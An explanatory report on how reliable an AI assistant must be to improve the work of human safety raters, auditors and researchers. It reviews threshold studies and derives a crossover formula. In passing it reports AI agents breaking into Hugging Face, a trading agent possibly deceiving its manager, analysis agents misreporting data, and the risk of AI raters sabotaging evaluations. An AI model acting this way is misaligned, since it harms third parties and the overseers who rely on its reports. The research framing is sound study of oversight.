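# How reliable an AI assistant must be to help safety researchers and evaluators

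## What it means for an assistant to help

People who check AI systems for safety increasingly use AI systems to help them. They may read a second model's comments while rating a model's answers, search a model's records with software that marks suspicious passages, or leave part of a research project to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. All of these helpers make mistakes. A helper that is nearly always right will usually improve the work, and one that is no better than guessing will usually make it worse, so there should be a level of accuracy in between at which people do equally well with or without the helper.

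An assistant here means an AI system that gives a person advice, flags, critiques, evidence or draft work on a task the person remains responsible for. Its reliability is its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right. The unaided baseline is how well the same people do the same task without the assistant. The crossover is the level of reliability below which people do worse with the assistant than without it.

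### The people and their tasks

Raters judge an AI model's outputs, and developers use those judgements to train or evaluate the model. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed raters single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and asked them to do some research online and decide whether each sentence was accurate. Some raters also had an AI fact-checker, which searched the web, picked out quotations and, in some versions of the experiment, gave a verdict.

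Other rating tasks concern conduct. In one from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), an AI trading agent has bought shares after receiving insider tips, and raters decide whether its message to its manager is deceptive. One message disclosed the tips, so the correct answer was "no", and all three raters who worked alone gave it. Three others first read an assistant's candidate answers, a "yes" and a "no" with a reason for each, and all three chose "yes". This is a clear case of an assistant making people's judgments worse, but Shi and colleagues selected the example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

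An auditor looks for bad behaviour in records of what AI agents did, usually transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a transcript as the log of an agent's activity: the instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools return. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes two software tools that auditors can use to analyse transcripts, Docent and Inspect Scout. Docent's developers used it to discover, among other things, that some benchmarks contained unsolvable problems.

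There can be far more material than people can read. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The investigators left most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They spot-checked what they could and deferred to the agents on much of the rest.

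A red-teamer provokes bad behaviour instead of waiting for it to appear in a log. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play a flight-booking agent's customer and steer the agent into breaking its 20 operating rules. One rule, for example, required the agent to get confirmation before booking. Over 50 conversations, the best version of the trained model exposed breaches of 60% of the rules, compared with 35% for a larger model without the training.

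An alignment researcher studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and may ask an agent to write the code for an experiment, run it and chart the results. The agent can make mistakes other than giving a wrong verdict. In the METR investigation, one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and the investigators took some time to notice. Measuring reliability in work like this first requires deciding what counts as a case, such as a chart, a single claim or a whole experiment.

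### Better than whom?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which the task was to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 69%. The assistant helped the people, but the AI alone was more accurate than the two together. When the same experimenters ran the same design with photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

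Vaccaro and colleagues use "augmentation" for a person-AI combination that beats the person alone, and "synergy" for one that beats both the person and the AI working alone. Beating the AI alone is a third test, and people often confuse it with the other two. The table applies the comparisons to the hotel and bird tasks and to two studies of AI oversight.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Better than people alone? | Better than AI alone? |
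|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes | No |
| Bird photographs (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Checking AI-written sentences (Jain and colleagues) | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Eight safety-relevant datasets, with Gemini (Shi and colleagues) | 64.6% | 64.9% | 66.5% | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows need some explanation. Jain and colleagues took the majority vote of several raters. For the combination, they kept the AI's verdict wherever the AI was confident, and raters who had seen its evidence decided the remaining sentences. Shi and colleagues used committees of three raters, whose assistant split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers. By their figures, the raters and Gemini achieved synergy by a small margin. But Claude Sonnet, another model in the study, scored 67.0% without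 any raters, so a manager who could pick any system would still have left the raters out. Shi and colleagues also could not show that the assistant was randomly assigned to raters, so differences between the raters may explain part of the two-point gap.

The right test depends on whether a person has to make the decision anyway. If so, the assisted person should be compared with the unaided person. Vaccaro and colleagues have in mind cases where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not share human values, and much safety work is of this kind. Jain and colleagues point out that an advanced AI rater might learn to sabotage the rating process, which is a reason to keep people in charge even when the AI scores higher. The crossover should therefore be measured against the unaided person.

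Comparing the pair with the assistant alone shows whether the person's involvement improves accuracy. If it doesn't, the case for keeping the person has to rest on something else, such as trust or accountability. Synergy is the standard for someone who can choose freely among the person, the assistant and the pair. It requires the person and the assistant to make at least some of their mistakes on different cases.

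The gap between these standards is large in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination trailed the AI by 0.54. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, an assistant that becomes better than its users can still help them, even though their corrections make its work worse on balance.

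These averages may understate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Synergy tended to be positive when participants got explanations from the AI and also learned the answers (0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero), but was clearly negative when they got explanations alone (−0.31). None of the studies varied this feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. An auditor who rarely finds out which verdicts were right is presumably more like the participants without feedback.

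The unaided baseline can also change. In the fact-checking study, individual raters scored 75.1% at first and, as a pool with more practice, 82.7% in a later round. The same assistant could therefore beat the first baseline and fall short of the second. Vaccaro remarks in an article from the MIT Sloan business school that many organisations overestimate the systems they already have. Randomised comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together are one way to check.

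Saving time is a separate benefit from improving accuracy. An assistant that halves the hours without changing accuracy still does some good, and one that improves accuracy may make the work take longer. Time and accuracy do not reliably rise together. Shi and colleagues timed their raters and found that large increases in time per item did not consistently come with better answers. Whether an assistant helps also depends on how much time the unaided researcher gets. The METR investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their agents' errors, but that an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in six days without the agents.

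### Hits, misses and rare problems

An auditor's question about a transcript often comes down to yes or no: does it contain the bad behaviour? Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for decisions of this sort, has four possible outcomes. A hit is a flag on a real problem and a miss is a failure to flag one. A false alarm is a flag where there is no problem, and a correct rejection is silence where silence is right. Several measures follow from counting these:

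- Reliability = (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all cases. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on people who work with automated alarms, uses the term "overall success likelihood".
- Base rate = (hits + misses) ÷ all cases, the share of cases in which a real problem is present.
- Hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses), the share of real problems that the assistant flags.
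- Flag precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms), the share of flags that are true. The literature has the name "positive predictive value" for it.

If 20 of 1,000 transcripts are bad, the assistant catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 good ones.

| | Bad transcripts | Good transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 hits | 98 false alarms | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 misses | 882 correct rejections | 884 |
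| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The assistant is right on 18 + 882 = 900 of the 1,000 transcripts, a reliability of 90%. Its flag precision is 18 ÷ 116, or 15.5%, so about five flags in six are wrong. A tool that never flags anything would be right on all 980 good transcripts, a reliability of 98%, but would catch none of the 20 bad ones. An assistant that missed all 20 bad transcripts and flagged 80 good ones would also have a reliability of 90%.

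Precision is low because the base rate is low. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 transcripts were bad, and the assistant still caught 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones. Its reliability would still be 90%, but with 360 hits and 60 false alarms, its flag precision would be 86%. Laboratory experiments tend to have high base rates because, as Schuler notes, real hazards are rare and experimenters raise their frequency. Auditors tend to face low ones, and AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda warns that a human auditor may see a stream of data that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch the exceptions.

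Sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime") measures how well a detector tells bad cases from good ones, regardless of how readily it raises a flag. It is calculated as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 is chance performance, and 5 is close to perfect. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, d′ is about 2.6 whether 20 or 400 of the transcripts are bad. It is therefore a fair description of the assistant but a poor guide to how likely a flagged transcript is to be bad, because that also depends on how many of the transcripts are bad.

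The invented rates are close to real ones. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), an AI auditor flagged 81.5% of unsafe agent traces and 11.8% of safe ones. A cheaper version, which used tuned rules to decide when to call the auditor, flagged 72.8% of unsafe traces and 5.9% of safe ones. On the 1,000 transcripts above, the auditor would be about 88% reliable and the cheaper version about 94%, even though the cheaper version would miss more of the bad transcripts.

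Whether an assistant helps an auditor depends on how the auditor would have worked without it. An auditor with time to read only 116 of the 1,000 transcripts can expect two or three bad ones in a random selection. The 116 that the assistant flags include 18, so its poor precision hardly matters. Another auditor has time to read all 1,000 and would have found 19 of the 20 bad ones alone. If this auditor comes to trust the assistant and reads only what it flags, they will miss at least one bad transcript that they would otherwise have found. The assistant is 90% reliable in both cases, well above the 70% that Schuler cites as the crossover for older kinds of automation, so a single reliability figure is not enough to determine whether an assistant helps when problems are rare.

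## The 70 per cent threshold and how firm it is

The 70% figure comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), a review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who studied how pilots use automated aids. Diagnostic automation interprets raw information for a person. A collision warning, for example, uses the positions and headings of two aircraft to sound an alarm when they might collide. Wickens and Dixon concluded that people do better without such an aid once its reliability falls below 70%. Researchers still cite this figure, though the evidence behind it is thin.

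### How Wickens and Dixon got to 70%

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, describe the method in detail, because they later repeated it for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A study had to meet four conditions to qualify:

- Users could see all the raw data, and the aid had no information that they lacked.
- The researchers tested people without the aid as well as with it, and the aid was sometimes wrong.
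- The researchers gave enough detail for a reader to calculate the aid's reliability.
- Users had met the aid's errors in training, or at least knew that it made some.

Wickens and Dixon give the number of studies as 20 in their abstract, while Rein and colleagues count 16. The regression used 35 comparisons between aided and unaided people. There were more comparisons than studies because many researchers tested several levels of reliability or measured several things, such as errors and response time.

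Wickens and Colcombe's experiment in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* shows the usual set-up. Twelve student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target on the screen. At the same time, they watched a small traffic display in the corner for aircraft that would pass within three miles of their own. An alert helped them, but it was only 75% reliable. Of 80 aircraft, 46 were real conflicts, and the alert missed 10 of those and gave 10 false alarms. The pilots knew it could make both kinds of error, and they could always look at the traffic display and judge for themselves.

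Wickens and Dixon gave each of their 35 comparisons an impact score. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if the difference was not statistically significant. Comparisons from studies that tested several levels of reliability could also score 2 or −2, but only a few did. For example, if people did worse with an 80% reliable aid than with none, and worse still with a 60% reliable one, the 80% aid scored −1 and the 60% aid −2.

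They then fitted a straight line to the scores, with reliability as the predictor. The line sloped upwards, so people gained more from better aids, and it crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. An aid below 70% was therefore more likely to hurt than to help. Because the line is straight, the expected effect changes gradually around 70%, and it is close to zero for both a 68% aid and a 72% aid. Wickens and Colcombe also gave an approximate threshold, "around" 0.75, in their paper published the same year. They added that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

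The impact scores are a crude measure, because they don't reflect the size of an effect and they depend on how many people took part. Rein and colleagues list one experiment in which an aid improved performance by 0.75 standard deviations but the result was not statistically significant, and another in which an improvement of 0.43 was significant. On Wickens and Dixon's scale, the larger improvement would score 0 and the smaller one 1.

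### The FAA's reanalysis

The FAA had a practical reason to check the number. Its Conflict Probe software predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, when two aircraft will come too close. Only one of the two controllers at a workstation had its warnings on screen, and the agency was considering showing them to the other, who works from the radar display. Controllers generally thought the software raised too many false alerts. Rein and colleagues therefore set out to find out how accurate it had to be.

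They kept Wickens and Dixon's four conditions but applied them more strictly. They dropped studies whose unaided condition was not really comparable with the aided one, and studies that compared unaided people only with an average over several levels of reliability. They kept nine of the 16 studies and added three, which gave them 12 studies and 34 comparisons. They also replaced the impact scores with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the aided and unaided averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive d means the aid helped. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

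The line that fitted these data best was:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

Setting d to zero gives a crossover of 4.64 ÷ 7.11, or 0.65. By the same formula, a 60% reliable aid would lower performance by about 0.4 standard deviations. A 75% reliable aid would raise it by about 0.7, and a 90% reliable aid would raise it by about 1.8.

| | Wickens and Dixon | Rein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 16 or 20 | 12 |
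| Comparisons | 35 | 34 |
| Measure of benefit | Impact score, −2 to 2 | Cohen's d |
| Crossover | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 95% interval | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.39 to 0.72 |

The two crossovers are close, but they share nine studies, so the second is only partly independent of the first. The second interval is also much wider. Rein and colleagues drew a million random samples of 34 comparisons from their set, allowing repeats, and fitted a line to each. The middle 95% of the crossovers ran from 0.39 to 0.72, which includes aids that do worse than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in effects. Two comparisons from one visual search experiment had very large effects, 5.78 and 6.46, and removing them lowered the crossover to 0.62.

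A more serious weakness is that nearly all the evidence of harm comes from one research group. People did worse with an aid than without one in only two of the 12 studies, both from Dixon and Wickens's own group and both using similar flight tasks. In one, pilots and students operated simulated unmanned aircraft. In the other, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), first issued as a technical report, students flew a simulated aircraft. Rein and colleagues point out that nobody could calculate a crossover without these two studies. Every other comparison showed a benefit or no difference, so a line through them would have no results on the harmful side of zero.

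The problem is easy to see when the 34 comparisons are in order of reliability.

| Reliability of the aid | Comparisons | People did worse with the aid | Range of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–64% | 8 | 7 | −2.37 to 0.37 |
| 67–78% | 13 | 0 | 0.00 to 3.23 |
| 80–88% | 6 | 2 | −0.33 to 1.59 |
| 95–98% | 7 | 0 | 0.43 to 6.46 |

All eight comparisons in the top row come from the two flight studies, and so do the two negative results at 80%. None of the other ten studies tested an aid below 67%, so it is hard to say whether low reliability or this group's flight tasks did the harm. Reliability probably contributed, because the operators of unmanned aircraft did worse with a 64% aid than with an 80% one. The task clearly mattered too, because even the 80% aid didn't help those operators, whereas people in a visual search experiment benefited greatly from an aid that was only 67% reliable.

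The original review had slightly more evidence of harm. Five of its 16 studies reported significant harm from the aid, but three of the five did not directly compare aided with unaided people, so Rein and colleagues excluded them. An aid must start to hurt people who follow it below some level of reliability, but the evidence that this level is generally near 70% is weak.

Rein and colleagues also tried other measures of the aid's accuracy. Neither its hit rate nor its flag precision predicted whether people would benefit (the correlation was 0.18 for both, which could easily be chance). A higher false-alarm rate seemed to go with smaller benefits, but with larger ones after they removed four extreme comparisons. These measures may still matter, because there were few studies and many did not report enough detail to calculate a false-alarm rate. In the simulated-flight study, two aids with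 the same 60% reliability had very different effects depending on whether they tended to miss problems or to raise false alarms.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

Both reviews looked for an absolute threshold, a single level of reliability that would apply to all users. A relative threshold would depend on how well users do without help.

A relative threshold is easiest to justify for someone who copies the assistant every time. Their accuracy becomes the assistant's, so the crossover is their unaided baseline. An assistant that is 75% reliable would raise a novice's accuracy from 55% to 75% but lower an expert's from 95% to 75%. Most people don't copy everything. If they tend to follow the assistant when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, they can gain from an assistant less accurate than themselves, and the crossover falls below their baseline. If they choose badly, the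 crossover rises above their baseline.

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues gives this argument some support, although they were not looking for a threshold. When the person was stronger than the AI, the two together beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was stronger, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

On average, people gained from both weaker and stronger AI, and gained more when the AI was better than they were. The reversal comes from the baseline, which is the better of the two. When the AI was stronger, the baseline was the AI alone, so the combination fell short of the AI's score but still beat people alone by 0.74. When people were stronger, the baseline was the unaided person, so the 0.46 is a gain over people alone. The size of the benefit depended on the gap between the AI and the person, as expected if the threshold is relative. But the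 crossover must usually have been below the users' own accuracy, or the weaker AIs would not have helped.

In the experiment with hotel reviews and bird photographs, the AI was equally accurate on both tasks and the participants came from the same pool. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points on the hotel reviews, where it was more accurate than they were, and by 9 points on the birds, where it was less accurate. A rule that an assistant must be more accurate than its user would have ruled out the AI for the bird task, even though it helped people there.

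There are reasons for caution about these averages. More than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies, and smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when researchers mostly publish successes. The overall shortfall of 0.23 against the better of the person or the AI working alone may also depend on when the studies were done. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the supervision of advanced AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

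Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier review in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. They limited the search to peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results for which researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

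The best predictor of whether AI helped was again which party was better alone. People gained by a wide margin over their unaided performance when the AI was stronger, but not when they were stronger. This is less encouraging than the 2024 result, in which weaker AIs still produced a gain of 0.46, and it suggests that the accuracy at which generative AI starts to help may be closer to the user's own. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory because the studies with stronger AIs may differ from the others in many ways. The method also has risks. A second AI agent, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it checked for them.

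One recent study is hard to reconcile with either kind of threshold. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people who took multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older language models. Alone, they got 55.5% right. Llama-3.1-8B got only 39% right, yet people who talked to it improved by about 16 percentage points. Those who talked to GPT-4o, which got 71% right, improved by about 24 points. An absolute threshold of 70% would have ruled out Llama, and so would a rule that an assistant must outperform its user.

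That 39% is not comparable with the percentages in the alarm studies. Guessing is right 25% of the time on a question with four possible answers, so an adviser who is right 39% of the time can still help, but on a yes-or-no question that adviser would be less accurate than guessing. The participants always worked alone first, so practice could have helped them. Riedl and Weidmann checked this with 3,056 further answers and a model that estimates learning and fatigue separately, and concluded that the order did not explain the gain.

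The conversation itself seems to have mattered, because people improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone. Riedl and Weidmann also applied the same analysis to an older set of experiments, in which 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. These people improved almost only on questions that the AI got right, and they did worse than people working alone on every question that it got wrong. Their overall result therefore depended on how often the AI was right. A reliability threshold makes sense for advice of this kind, which includes most flags and verdicts. It makes much less sense for an assistant that people can question, because they may learn something useful from a wrong answer.

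### Whether the figures carry over to safety work

The 65% and 70% figures come from experiments on alarms and cues, mostly in simulated flying, driving and visual search. They apply to raters, auditors and researchers only if the same conditions hold in their work.

Participants in the experiments could usually check an alarm by looking at a display. A rater who judges a single sentence or a short answer is in much the same position. The METR investigators had full access to about 1,300 transcripts, but in six days they could read very little of the material. People who can't check the assistant will catch fewer of its errors, which raises the threshold. But they would also have achieved little without it, so even a mediocre assistant may be an improvement, which lowers the threshold. People may also not read data that they could easily check. Schuler pooled earlier experiments and found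 that people check the raw information less often as the aid gets better.

**Users know that the assistant makes mistakes.** This condition holds in a weak sense, because everybody who works in AI safety knows this in general. But Wickens and Colcombe's pilots experienced 20 errors in each 14-minute session, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn how the alert behaved. An auditor with a newly released model may not know how often it errs or on what, and may replace it before finding out. Berger and colleagues think that this kind of learning matters a great deal. The typical experiment in the 2024 review gave people about 30 cases, with no practice, and didn't tell them the correct answers. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants did learn to side with an AI that was better than they were, if they had informative signals to learn from. The crossover for a given assistant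 may therefore fall as its users gain experience with it.

**A second task competes for attention.** This was true of only some of the experiments. In 19 of the 34 comparisons in the FAA's reanalysis, people had only the task that the aid helped with, and none of them did worse with it. All nine negative results came from people with several tasks, on tasks that were not their main one. Raters and auditors normally have one main task, so most of them are not in the situation that produced the evidence of harm. A long queue of unread transcripts could have a similar effect, since time spent checking one flag leaves less for the others, though working through a queue is different from having to keep an aircraft in the air.

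**The users are equally skilled.** Most participants were not experts in the task. Rein and colleagues suspect that experienced air traffic controllers could do worse with an aid that is 80% or even 90% reliable, because they already perform very well without one. A relative threshold implies the same, but the only study on their list with certified controllers did not find this. A 67% reliable aid made almost no difference to the controllers' performance (d = 0.07), and a 75% reliable one improved it (d = 0.49). In safety work, unaided accuracy varies a lot from task to task. Raters working alone scored about 81% when checking AI-written sentences and about 65% across eight safety-relevant datasets, so the same crossover is unlikely to apply to both.

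**The assistant's errors are unrelated to the user's.** An alarm's faults may have nothing to do with the cases its users find difficult. A language model's errors are more likely to be related to its users' errors, because it has learned from the same writing as they have. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on AI in research, warns that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. If they are, the user will find it harder to notice the assistant's mistakes and the threshold should be higher, but neither review gives guidance on how much higher.

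The condition that reliability means the same thing in each case fails most clearly when problems are rare. Rein and colleagues found that Conflict Probe over Washington was up to 96.4% reliable if it got credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, but at most 19.2% reliable if it did not. The first figure is far above both crossovers and the second is far below them. Many of the ignored pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them. The alarm experiments did not settle which way to count, because some researchers left out correct rejections, while in other studies correct rejections made up as much as 95% of the cases.

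Anyone who measures an auditing assistant faces the same choice. The assistant in the earlier example, with 18 hits and 98 false alarms in 1,000 transcripts, is 90% reliable if the 882 good transcripts it left alone count in its favour, and 15% reliable if they don't. Splitting each transcript into a hundred steps, nearly all of them harmless, could raise the 90% figure without the assistant finding any more bad transcripts. An auditor can't meaningfully compare either figure with 65% or 70%.

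## Calculating the crossover from gains and losses

The alarm reviews estimated the crossover by comparing many studies of aids with different reliabilities. A single study of one assistant can also give an estimate if the experimenters report people's accuracy separately for the cases the assistant got right and the cases it got wrong.

### The formula

Let *a* be the assistant's reliability. On cases the assistant gets right, people's accuracy rises by G (the gain when right) compared with working alone. On cases it gets wrong, their accuracy falls by L (the loss when wrong). The assistant is right on a share *a* of all cases and wrong on the remaining 1 − *a*, so the overall change in people's accuracy is:

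change = *a*G − (1 − *a*)L

At the crossover the change is zero, so *a*G = (1 − *a*)L. Solving for *a* gives:

crossover = L ÷ (G + L)

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives an invented example in which a person who is 60% accurate alone gets an aid that is 70% accurate. The person considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, whether or not it is right. Considering the advice takes time, so the person solves only 40% of the problems on which they reject it. When the aid is right, the person is right 70% of the time (50% from accepting the advice and 20% from solving the problem after rejecting it), so the gain over working alone, G, is 10 points. When the aid is wrong, the person is right only 20% of the time, so the loss, L, is 40 points. Overall accuracy falls to 55%, even though the aid is more accurate than its user. The crossover is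 L ÷ (G + L), which is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.80.

The crossover depends only on the ratio of the loss, L, to the gain, G. It is 0.50 if they are equal and 0.67 if the loss is twice the gain. The 70% figure from the alarm studies corresponds to a loss about 2.3 times as large as the gain. If wrong advice does no damage, L is zero and the crossover falls to zero, because even an assistant that is rarely right does some good. If right advice brings no benefit and wrong advice does damage, no assistant is accurate enough to help.

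Each percentage point of reliability above or below the crossover changes people's accuracy by (G + L) ÷ 100 points, which is half a point in the example. If G and L stay the same at every level of reliability, the change in accuracy forms a straight line when plotted against reliability, which is the shape both alarm reviews fitted to their data.

G and L depend on what people do when they disagree with the assistant. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, describe this with two rates: how often people adopt right advice that contradicts their own answer, and how often they adopt wrong advice that does. Their model assumes that people keep their answer when the assistant agrees with it, and that the assistant's errors are unrelated to the user's. If *h* is the user's unaided accuracy, it implies:

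G = (1 − *h*) × rate of adopting right advice

L = *h* × rate of adopting wrong advice

Across ten datasets, people adopted right advice that contradicted them 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. With these rates, the crossover is 0.47 for a user who is 60% accurate alone and 0.70 for one who is 80% accurate. It is higher for the more accurate user because they have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. For someone who always copies the assistant, both rates are 100% and the crossover is *h*, the relative threshold.

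### Applying it to safety tasks

Shi and colleagues provide the figures needed to apply the formula to safety work. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items in eight datasets. Three raters judged each item in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer. The conditions were:

- **No assistant.** Raters saw only the item.
- **Three candidate answers.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three likely answers, each with a short reason. Raters saw them in random order, without the model's confidence in each.
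- **Subtask delegation.** Gemini 3 Flash split the question into parts and tried each part several times. Where its attempts mostly agreed, it filled in the answer, which raters could change. Raters answered the other parts themselves, and Gemini combined everything into a final answer for them to review.

Shi and colleagues searched more than 40 datasets for ones on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that people would have something to contribute. For example, they rejected a test of finding hidden flaws in code because the model scored 95.8% on it. The assistants' reliability of about 65% therefore partly reflects the choice of hard tasks.

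They then sorted the items by whether the same model, working alone, had answered correctly. On items Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without its help and 20.6% with it, so L was 16.1 points.

| | Three answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.3% | about 63.4% |
| People alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with the assistant | 61.7% | 64.5% |
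| Gain when right (G) | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| Loss when wrong (L) | 16.1 points | 14.4 points |
| Crossover | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Shi and colleagues do not report crossovers, so the last row is a calculation from their figures. The formula reproduces both of the changes they published:

- Sonnet: 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points
- Gemini: 0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 = +2.0 points

This shows that the published figures are consistent with each other. It doesn't test the formula, which must hold for any set of cases sorted in this way. (The 64.6% and 66.5% in the earlier comparison with Gemini cover only the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues held back for testing.)

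Gemini was slightly less accurate than Sonnet, but people did better with Gemini's help. Sonnet's accuracy was about 3.5 percentage points below the crossover for its kind of help, while Gemini's was about 8 points above the crossover for its own kind.

The figures also show how well raters chose between right and wrong advice. People alone were right on about 76% of the items that Sonnet got right, so G could be at most about 24 points. L could be at most 36.7 points. Raters who saw Sonnet's answers got 31% of the possible gain and 44% of the possible loss. With Gemini's subtasks, raters got 51% of the possible gain and 40% of the possible loss. If raters had copied Sonnet's standalone answers, they would have scored 65.3%, more than they did with or without its help.

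Seeing several answers did not keep raters from choosing the wrong one. On some items in the dataset on deceptive messages, Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the screen was right. Among raters who chose one of the answers on the screen for these items, only 11% picked the right one.

### One rater or a committee

The crossover also depends on how the results are averaged. Shi and colleagues also report figures for single raters instead of committees, with all eight datasets weighted equally. In these figures, G was 10.7 points and L was 12.6 for Sonnet's answers, so the crossover is 0.54. For Gemini's subtasks, G was 17.5 and L was 10.8, so the crossover is 0.38.

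The results differ partly because equal weighting gives more influence to a small dataset on which the assistants helped a lot, and partly because voting already corrects some of the mistakes that an assistant would correct. On questions about cultural knowledge, single raters improved from 60.2% when working alone to 66.9% with Sonnet's answers, but committees improved only from 71.0% to 71.6%. An assistant that would do little for a team that votes may therefore still help an auditor who works alone.

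Committee size matters for the same reason. Shi and colleagues at first included older ratings in the condition without an assistant, which gave it about seven raters per question on one dataset, compared with about three in the other conditions. The larger committees were more accurate, which reversed the apparent effect of the assistant until Shi and colleagues removed the older ratings.

### Differences between datasets

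The effect of the assistants varied widely from task to task. The table gives the committees' accuracy on the test items.

| Dataset and task | People alone | With Sonnet's answers | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-Aware: bias and fairness | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| SHADE-Arena: is this agent's behaviour suspicious? | about 61% | 66.0% | 71.7% |
| BBEH-Safety: reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 41.6% | 48.3% |
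| Attune: which of two AI replies did a user prefer? | 46.1% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| CulturalBench: cultural knowledge | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| SafeAgent: should a household robot refuse this task? | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| Liar's Bench: is this AI's message deceptive? | 46.9% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| FACTS: factual questions that call for a web search | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% |

The largest gains came on Diff-Aware, where people alone did badly and both models did much better (84.5% for Sonnet and 72.4% for Gemini), as expected if the threshold is relative. Larger gains and losses can also offset each other, leaving a small overall change. On SafeAgent, raters with an assistant did worse on unsafe plans and better on safe ones.

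The fall of 27 points on FACTS probably happened because the assistants could not search the web. Over all 300 FACTS items, including those outside the test set, Sonnet's answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. That is a loss of about 79 right answers, compared with a net loss of about 32 across the whole study. Without FACTS, people would have gained about 1.3 points from Sonnet's answers instead of losing 0.8. The crossover of 0.69 is an average over very different tasks, and a single poorly equipped assistant can change it substantially.

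### When wrong advice does no damage

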